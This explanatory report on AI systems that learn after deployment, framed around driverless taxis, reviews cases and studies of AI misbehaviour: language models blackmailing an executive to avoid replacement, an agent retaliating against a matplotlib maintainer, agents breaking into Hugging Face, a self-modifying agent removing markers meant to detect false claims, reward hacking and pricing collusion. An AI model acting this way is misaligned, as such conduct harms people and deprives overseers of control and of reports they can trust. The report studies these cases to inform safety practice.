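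But the researchers never saw the software at work. They could not tell whether it learned at all, kept learning after the stations installed it, or punished rival stations. A fixed rule, such as matching the price of the station across the road, might also soften competition. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, wrote cautiously in a later summary that adoption "may have softened competition".

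Language models can arrive at high prices much faster than Q-learning programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 models set prices in a similar simulated market. Each model received the recent price history and its own notes from earlier periods. The models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and the concerns they expressed about starting a price war seem to have helped keep prices up. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers run by language models colluded more when they could message one another.

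No model's weights changed in Fish and colleagues' experiment. The models' behaviour came from what they had absorbed about business in training, combined with their instructions and notes. So the conduct was prompted more than learned, even though nobody had asked for that result. If a taxi run by a language model were found braking at passengers, an investigator would need to read its instructions and saved notes before attributing the behaviour to its reward.

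### Attacks over apples, and a drone that never flew

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described another learned attack in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two simulated agents collect apples for a point each. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce, they learned to fire much more often, because removing a rival left more apples for the agent that fired. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more.

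The agents learned this harmful behaviour, which makes it a good early demonstration that aggression can arise without anyone rewarding it. It wasn't retaliation, because an agent had reason to fire even at a rival that had done nothing to it. A similar case on the road would be a self-driving taxi that learned to crowd cyclists out of a narrow lane because the space was useful.

Later experiments came closer to retaliation. In 2018 Hughes and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, lowered the reward of some agents whenever others were earning more. In a game where overharvesting destroys the orchard, these agents learned to use the beam against those that took too much. They were responding to the other agents' earlier behaviour, but the researchers had built the sensitivity to unequal earnings into the reward.

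A much better-known simulated attack was only a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a drone that earned points in a simulation for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to fire, so the drone killed the operator. When training penalised this, the drone destroyed the communications tower instead. After newspapers reported the story as a real test, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the simulation.

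The drone scenario is a reasonable thought experiment, but it can't show whether a learning algorithm would find the plan. The drone, like the taxi, would first have to try the attack in a simulator that allowed it. Leibo's agents did learn to attack, in a game that other researchers can rebuild and check.

### Chatbots that made threats

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a group of users early access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his posts, called him a threat to its security and wrote that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Other users reported that it insulted them or declared its love for them.

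The exchange with von Hagen resembles retaliation because the chatbot threatened him over something he had done. But it could not carry out the threat, and nothing suggests that training had rewarded threats. Microsoft attributed the behaviour to very long chats, which could confuse the model, and to the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. That makes the threat look more like role-play, drawn from the many quarrels in human writing. Unlike Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, the Bing chatbot did not update its weights as it chatted. It could still react to news about itself because it could search for it. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

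Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested for more deliberate harm in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail stopped.

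These rates come from a fictional scenario written to leave the model few other options, and there is some sign that the models partly treated it as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The models had learned from their training how blackmail works, and the scenario prompted them to use it. They did not learn during the test. The blackmail was also not quite retaliation, because its purpose was to prevent the executive's next step. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

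### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A real case followed in February 2026, when an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act by itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the task was labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, who helps to maintain matplotlib, closed the request on the grounds that the project had intended the task for human contributors.

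The agent logged what happened next in *Two Hours of War* (2026). It looked up Shambaugh's earlier work and found that he had contributed speed improvements himself, including one smaller than the agent's own. It wrote a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. In the log, the agent described this under the heading "Counterattack" and listed lessons that included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

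The agent attacked Shambaugh's reputation after he rejected its code, and its log records the rejection as the reason, so the incident clearly fits the definition of retaliation. People disagreed about how much of the attack a human had directed.

The anonymous operator eventually sent Shambaugh a statement, which Shambaugh (2026) published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, told it to blog about its work, and mostly left it alone. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator seems to have left out a "not", since everything around it is a denial. After the agent reported angry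 reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally and kept it running for another six days.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His best evidence is the account's activity record, which he says shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. That makes a human impostor very unlikely, but someone could still have sent the agent a message during those eight hours, and only the operator has the logs that could rule this out. Gizmodo was more sceptical, and pointed out that an entry resembling a blank template had appeared on the agent's blog before the attack. The first-hand accounts agree that a human shaped the agent's character and neglected to supervise it, but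 only the operator says that no human ordered the post.

Whether the agent learned to retaliate is a separate question. The operator had switched it between models from several companies, and using a model this way does not normally change its weights. The agent also had a "soul" file, a page of plain English that it read at the start of every session. The file contained instructions not to stand down and not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you," along with an invitation to rewrite the file as it went along. The operator could not say when the line about not standing down had appeared.

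If the operator wrote that line, the conduct was prompted and fairly predictable. If the agent added it after reading arguments online, then the agent was learning while deployed, by changing a text file instead of its weights. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two. Dated copies of every version of the file would have settled the question, and they would have been easy to keep because the file is only about a page long.

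### An attack without a grudge

Autonomous systems can cause serious harm without retaliating. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face had done nothing to provoke the agents. The test had prompted them to attack computer systems, but not Hugging Face's, and training can teach agents to target the scoring. The case is closer to reward hacking than to revenge. A test normally runs a fixed model, so this kind of harm doesn't depend on learning after deployment. A monitor that looked only for hostility towards people who had provoked the agents would have missed it.

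### Narrow training that spreads

Nobody traced the conduct in these language model cases to a particular piece of training. Researchers have made that connection in experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct leads it to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another language model classified about 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some answers recommended violence as a way to make quick money or called for the end of humanity.

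A control model trained on secure code showed no such change. Another control, trained on the same insecure code but with the user in each example requesting it for a security class, showed little change. So the harmful code alone doesn't seem to produce the effect, and what the examples imply about the assistant's conduct appears to matter. A follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

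Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and other narrow data. The variant most relevant to the taxi starts with reward hacking. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models that had learned to game their rewards went on to misbehave more widely. In one study, the tasks they had gamed were harmless. If driving policies worked the same way, a taxi that had learned to exploit a gap in its reward might develop other bad behaviours besides the braking.

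The effect is less dependable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that most of the quick recovery seen in earlier work after a little good training disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

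The security-class control has not always replicated either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Dickson, working with open models in 2025, found more misalignment after the classroom version than in the untrained model. The paper's own graded results did not distinguish the two versions. These findings weaken the idea that the implied intention fully explains the effect, but not the evidence that the effect exists.

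Measurement is part of the problem, because most studies reuse a handful of questions and a single score that changes with the choice of grader. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and abusive language. They excluded items on the subject of the training. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and these comparison models hardly changed. Models with almost the same overall score could differ greatly in what they did wrong. The benchmark does not cover retaliation, so even a model that did well on it might retaliate.

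Driving policies are usually much smaller than the models in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows whether the same size threshold applies to driving networks. It is therefore still a conjecture that what a taxi company's cars learn about tailgaters would affect how they treat passengers.

The company could reduce this risk by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually master the narrow task before the wider misconduct appears. Stopping at that point avoided the misconduct in most cases and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. To do this, the company must save versions of the policy during training and test each one on situations that the new examples did not cover. Even then, a clean result would not guarantee that the policy is safe. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) examined three remedies that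 developers already use and found that they reduced the misconduct, but that particular cues, a few of them entirely harmless, could still trigger it. A taxi with that kind of flaw could pass a thousand simulated trips with shouting passengers and still brake hard when a passenger hums.

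## Choosing when a system may learn, and approving each change

After a driverless taxi starts carrying passengers, its company can freeze the driving policy, retrain it periodically and release new versions (batch updating), or let it keep learning as it drives (learning in service). The choice affects how fast a harmful behaviour can spread through the fleet and whether anyone has a chance to catch it first.

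| | Frozen policy | Batch updating | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gain | The policy on the road is the one the company tested | The fleet improves, and staff can test each version first | Taxis can adapt to new conditions within days |
| Main danger | Roads and passengers change, but the policy doesn't | A bad version passes its tests | Harmful behaviour develops between inspections |
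| How an error spreads | Every taxi has it from the first day | To every taxi that installs the release | Slowly if each taxi learns alone, quickly if they pool data |
| Rolling back | There may be no earlier version to restore | Reinstall the previous version | Requires saved copies, and the learning has to stop |

Taxis that pool their data can learn a harmful response much faster than a taxi learning alone. Suppose a fleet has 2,000 taxis, each makes 20 trips a day, and a passenger kicks the seats on one trip in 1,000. In the worked example, sharp braking became the normal response after about 400 kicking passengers. A fleet that pools its data would carry 40 such passengers a day and reach that point in ten days. A taxi learning alone would carry one every 50 days and take about 55 years.

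Under batch updating, the same data would not change any taxi until the next release, which could change all 2,000 overnight. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, warns that an update could lead to a cluster of crashes with a common cause. Safety estimates that treat each crash as independent would not predict such a cluster.

Restoring last month's policy stops the braking but doesn't correct the reward that favoured it. Unless the company also changes the reward, the next round of training may well produce the same behaviour. With pooled learning in service, the braking could return in another ten days.

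Freezing the policy avoids this, but it also preserves any fault the policy already has, as happened with the pricing programs that punished price cuts. A taxi with a frozen policy can also become less safe when its surroundings change, for example when a city introduces a new kind of junction.

### How driverless taxis learn in 2026

Ten years ago, many people expected cars to learn as they drove. PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?*, written soon after the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, predicted that driverless cars would almost certainly keep updating their own standards of acceptable driving. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe described Tesla's algorithms as "continually updated with new data". That phrase fits batch updating equally well, which the industry seems to have adopted.

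In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes a learning loop that runs on a simulator and an evaluation system called the Critic. The Critic's models analyse driving, pick out problematic scenarios and produce signals for training other models. Waymo (2026) says its driving software practises over billions of simulated miles and encounters complex situations there long before it meets them on public roads. Waymo also uses data from real streets, but *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that the resulting improvements go through validation and reach the taxis "through regular software releases".

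These are the company's own accounts, and they don't prove that nothing in a Waymo taxi adapts between releases, but they are consistent with the view among regulators. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a UN working document that makes the same distinction. According to the summary, regulated automotive safety systems do not learn incrementally in the field; retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate again before releasing it as a controlled update.

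Tesla also releases its driving software to cars in numbered versions. Faulty releases are already a danger for driverless taxis, but no major operator has publicly described a taxi that rewrites its own driving policy between releases, so the danger from learning in service remains mostly hypothetical.

### Can anyone certify a car that keeps changing?

Etzioni and Etzioni argued that nobody can certify a driverless car in advance if it keeps changing. Nine years later, ITF similarly described the AI code in automated vehicles as "neither stable nor fixed", and warned that code could substantially rewrite itself after approval, invalidating the certificate.

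One way to test the claim is to check whether the approved policy is still in the car a month later. Under batch updating, an inspector can do this by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the installed weights with that of the approved file. If even one weight has changed, the fingerprints will differ. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, wanted it to be possible to check throughout a vehicle's life that it has valid AI software installed, and also wanted a ban on self-learning functions in operation (Krid, 2021).

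A car that learned in service would fail the fingerprint check almost immediately, and the Etzionis' argument would fully apply to it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN officials discussing AI rules in 2021 identified continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to a whole fleet, as an issue for regulators. If 2,000 taxis each learned separately, there would soon be 2,000 different policies to certify. A single changing policy shared by all the taxis would need only one certificate, but that certificate might be out of date by the next morning.

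GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that OICA, the carmakers' international association, agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval should itself need approval. Under batch updating, an authority can therefore certify each version in turn.

But part of the Etzionis' worry still applies. If a company releases a version every few weeks and a thorough examination takes months, the authority will always be examining an old one. It may also lack the expertise. A proposal for a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, states that approval authorities and their technical services have no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. An authority could therefore certify the right version and still know little about how it treats a disruptive passenger.

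### When updates have surprised people

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known failure of a system that learned from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had induced it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to say, which requires no learning. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked, but it never published enough detail to show how many of the messages resulted from learning.

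The strangest case involving vehicles is probably one from San Francisco in the summer of 2024, when people living beside a car park that Waymo used complained that its empty taxis were honking at one another in the middle of the night. Waymo explained that it had recently introduced a feature that made a taxi honk when another car reversed too close to it. The feature had worked well on city streets, but in a car park full of manoeuvring Waymo taxis, they kept setting one another off. The cars were all behaving as designed, and the problem came from how they interacted. Waymo changed the software.

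In 2025, San Franciscans noticed that Waymo's taxis had become pushier in traffic. Waymo told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had set out to make them more assertive because very cautious taxis were getting in the way. It has not published how much of the change came from retraining and how much from written rules. Anyone approving such an update would want to know what else changed, because a policy that has become more likely to edge into a gap might also have become more likely to edge past a cyclist.

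Waymo had a more serious problem that autumn, when its taxis drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 taxis in December. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 violations, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. No public evidence connects the violations to the taxis' new assertiveness. Waymo has not shown publicly whether the fault lay in a learned part of the system, a written rule, or the way the two worked together.

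Tesla's driving software comes closest to the Etzionis' prediction that cars would learn to speed. In October 2025 Tesla reintroduced a speed setting called "Mad Max". Owners posted videos of cars exceeding the limit, and NHTSA asked the company about it. Someone at Tesla decided to offer that setting, so the fast driving did not surprise its developers. But Tesla had also been training its neural networks on recordings of human drivers, who often speed, so some of the cars' speed could come from imitation. Only Tesla has the records that would show whether it does.

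None of these vehicles is known to have learned the behaviour on the road. Blaming "the AI" for learning bad habits can distract from the people who chose a feature, approved a release or wrote the setting.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and code

Software agents can already learn in service by storing notes from one task and reading them before the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent's safety is affected when it changes its model's weights, its memory, its tools or its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

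One memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote notes summarising the strategies that had helped. When the researchers then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, even though its weights had not changed. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

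The same paper describes a learned shortcut similar to the taxi's. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent with a history of good feedback for reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the action that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases, but never did so when they had no memory.

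The researchers wrote a misleading pattern into those histories, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often real agents would develop one. Their simulation of a customer-service agent is more informative about how one could start. The agent handled 100 rounds of conversation, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. It behaved consistently until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then came to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but a monthly inspection could easily miss a change that happens in one afternoon.

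Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. In one method that Shao and colleagues tested, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them, without being given any harmful examples. All the models they tested that had trained on data they generated themselves became less safe, and in the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined fairly steadily. Another agent, which had learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing some harmful instructions.

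Tools cause a different problem, because a tool that is safe for one task can be unsafe for another. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight models, covering 25 kinds of weakness. They gave each agent an ordinary task that might lead it to write a small program, then a similar task where security mattered. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the program had a flaw or because the agent used a sound program carelessly. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular public software, the best model refused to adopt the software in only 7.28% of cases.

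The workflow result is perhaps the hardest to anticipate, because the change looks harmless. An automatic method spent 20 rounds improving how a group of agents wrote code, and ended up having them make three attempts and pick one. Refusals of dangerous requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous one when the request was for malicious software.

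Simple instructions helped, but they didn't fully restore safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Telling agents to check outside software for danger raised the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%, but that model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious programs.

An agent can also edit the program that runs it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent do this over 80 rounds, and its success rate on a test of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. They also tried rewarding it for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false claims. The researchers could trace this change because they had kept an archive of the versions and the changes between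 them.

The taxi company's fleet could still learn even if its policy's weights are frozen. Suppose each taxi stores a short note about every passenger and reads it when that person books again. If the notes record which responses stopped the kicking, the fleet could learn to retaliate. The fingerprint check would not detect this, because the weights would still be the ones the authority approved. An inspector should therefore ask what the taxi stores from one trip to the next, and include those files in the check.

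### A release procedure

Suppose the taxi company wants its fleet to merge more smoothly onto fast roads. Before it retrains anything, it should write down what may change. The new version may choose different speeds and gaps when merging, but it should behave as before everywhere else. The engineers can then recognise any other difference as unintended.

The company then retrains the policy and keeps the data, the reward, the training code and the resulting weights, so it can repeat or undo the retraining. Next, it runs the old and new versions on the same recorded trips and lists where they choose different actions. Suppose they differ on 900 of 100,000 trips, and 860 of those involve merging. The engineers should start with the other 40. If a passenger was kicking the seats on 12 of them, the company may have found in an afternoon a behaviour that would have taken weeks to find on the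 road.

A recording can show only the first moment when the versions behave differently. Once the new version brakes where the old one drove on, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. To see what would happen next, the engineers need a simulator with passengers who react.

They should compare the new version with a fixed reference from the fleet's early days as well as with the version it replaces. If each monthly release makes 2% more hard stops than the last, each change may look negligible, but after a year the fleet makes 27% more. The steady decline in Shao and colleagues' models suggests this is worth checking.

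If the comparison looks good, the company can release the new version to 20 of its 2,000 taxis for two weeks. At 20 trips a day each, they will make 5,600 trips and encounter five or six kicking passengers. If the new version has learned to retaliate, staff will probably see several hard stops with no obstacle ahead. They will almost certainly not see an injury, which is much rarer.

The company should also choose those 20 taxis carefully. If they are spread across the city, they may rarely meet, and the trial would miss a problem like the honking. Keeping half of them in one depot would be an easy way to look for such a problem.

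Before the trial begins, managers should agree on what would end it. They might decide, for example, to return all 20 taxis to the old version after two unexplained hard stops with a disturbance in the cabin. A named person on each shift needs the authority to do this without calling a meeting. If the trial goes well, the company can extend the release to 200 taxis and then to the whole fleet, while keeping the old version ready to reinstall. The company should also practise reinstalling that version, since an untested rollback may fail when needed.

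Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a demanding process in which the company judges readiness by twelve criteria, including whether it has monitoring in place to catch new risks. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as it did before its first deployment. This is a good policy, but its effectiveness depends heavily on who decides whether an update is relevant to safety. For example, a feature that honks at reversing cars may not have seemed to need much scrutiny.

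A staged release also prolongs the danger when the fault is in the old version. If taxis are driving past stopped school buses, a two-week trial of the repair on 20 vehicles leaves the other 1,980 with a known fault. Releasing an untested repair to the whole fleet is risky too, so it would be better to restrict the fleet during the trial, for example by keeping taxis away from school routes when buses are running. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children.

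### What the law requires when the software changes

The closest legal model for this procedure comes from medicine. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then release changes that stay within the plan without a new application. Congress established this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

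These plans apply only to medical devices, and may not transfer easily to self-driving taxis. The manufacturer of a program that looks for tumours in scans can retrain it on scans from another machine and count how many tumours it finds. A driving policy has no separate weights for merging, so a plan that permits "better merging" can't guarantee that nothing else will change. A vehicle regulator could still require a written statement of what may change, and ask the company to explain every change the statement doesn't cover.

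For cars, the main rule on changes after sale is UN Regulation 156, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether the change affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, get the change approved. It must also keep records that identify the software in each type of vehicle.

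The regulation includes a narrow form of rollback. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover a policy that installs correctly and then brakes at passengers, so an official who wants a company to be able to withdraw bad driving behaviour needs to ask for that separately.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises AI guidance that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted in June 2024. The guidance recommends that updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer goes back through certification. How much this restricts retraining depends on what counts as significant. Retraining changes almost every weight slightly, and a change too small to notice in ordinary traffic can still affect the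 few passengers who kick the seats.

On 24 June 2026, the same forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) quotes meeting records in which the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

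This approach suits batch updating quite well because a company's procedures and monitoring continue from one version to the next, whereas a test that a car passed in March is weak evidence about the version it runs in September. But a poor safety case can convince an authority that doesn't know how to examine one, and the UN proposal quoted earlier suggests that many authorities don't know how.

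The part that provides for type approval, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months (United Nations, 2026). It could take effect at the end of January 2027. The European Union already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which it amended in 2026 to add requirements for automated valet parking.

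In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in mainly when something goes wrong. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited views on a parallel UN text and on how it might relate to future American action. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

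The EU AI Act has provisions specifically for systems that keep learning. If the provider of a high-risk system planned a change in advance and documented it at the first assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. The FDA's approach is similar. Providers must also reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs feed back into what it learns later, which would be relevant to a taxi learning from passengers who had reacted to its own braking.

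But these provisions do not apply directly to a driverless taxi. The act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval law, and its requirements for high-risk systems can apply to vehicles only when legislators write them into future vehicle rules. Those requirements have also been delayed, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A taxi company's description of its fleet as "compliant with the AI Act" therefore gives very little information about how the company approves an update.

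## Testing for harm that appears rarely

A company could test its driverless taxi for months and never see it brake sharply in response to abuse, because test passengers are usually employees, who have no reason to scream or kick the dashboard. Members of the public sometimes do. Suppose one ride in 500 is abusive. The taxi in the running example brakes sharply on almost all of those rides, and about one such braking in 2,000 injures somebody, which makes about one injury in a million rides.

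The braking is far more common than the injuries, but it is easy to overlook in a log. Suppose the taxi also stops hard for traffic on one ride in 50. In 100,000 rides, it makes 2,000 hard stops for traffic and 200 because of abuse. An engineer who checks only the total sees a 10% rise and may blame it on a busy month.

### How many rides without an injury are enough?

Let p be the chance of an injury on an abusive ride, and suppose it is the same on every such ride. The chance of n abusive rides in a row without an injury is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest injury rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

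(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n rides pass without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 in 2,000 abusive rides lead to injury, the company therefore needs 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 abusive rides with nobody hurt. If one ride in 500 is abusive, it has to run about 3 million ordinary rides to observe that many.

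Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. For smaller samples there is an exact version, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives for early medical trials. After ten clean rides the exact bound is 26% and the short rule gives 30%, but after 6,000 the difference is negligible.

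The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a clean record this long would turn up at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the taxi has a 95% chance of being safe. The rule also treats each ride as an independent trial. If the same dozen passengers account for most of the 6,000 abusive rides, the company has learned much more about those people than about other passengers.

Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), so it could complete 3 million in about six weeks. A test fleet of 20 taxis, each making 20 trips a day, would need more than 20 years. But a large operator would be running the test on its customers. If the true rate of harm were 1 in a million rides, about three customers would be hurt during the test.

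A taxi that is ten times safer than required can still fail this test. If it injures somebody on 1 in 20,000 abusive rides, there is a 26% chance of at least one injury in 6,000 such rides. After one injury, the company needs about 9,500 abusive rides in total to support the same claim.

### Why a new version weakens the old evidence

The calculation assumes that p stays constant. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that inferring safety from accident-free driving assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it has changed.

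Suppose the taxi company records 5,000 clean abusive rides with one version of its policy and 1,000 more with the next. If the company pools them, the bound is 1 in 2,000. If it counts only the new version's rides, the bound is about 1 in 333. The problem is much worse for a taxi that learns in service, because its policy may change after every ride, so hardly any of the record comes from the current policy.

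Discarding the data from all the old rides would be wasteful if the two versions behave almost identically. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who have seen no events should use and state everything else they know, because deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when somebody uses them in a later calculation. The company might, for example, count each old ride as a tenth of a new one, which would give it the equivalent of 1,500 rides and a bound of 1 in 500. But it has to justify the tenth, and general similarity isn't enough, because two versions can agree on 99.9% of rides and differ on the ones with a kicking passenger. An inspector should ask how the company compared the versions on abusive rides.

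### The 275-million-mile calculation

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND on how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the same rule, with miles in place of rides: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

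That is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all, which would take the hundred cars roughly 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes less driving. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

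Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and would need simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies in addition to road tests. They noted that as the cars improve, it takes many millions of miles of driving to verify that a change in their performance is real. A company that releases new versions every few weeks will rarely drive that far with any one of them.

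### What Waymo's safety record can show

Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has almost reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that its taxis had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

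Waymo published these figures about itself, but it also released the underlying data. In an outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate, with 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people normally report to the police. This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers where they operate.

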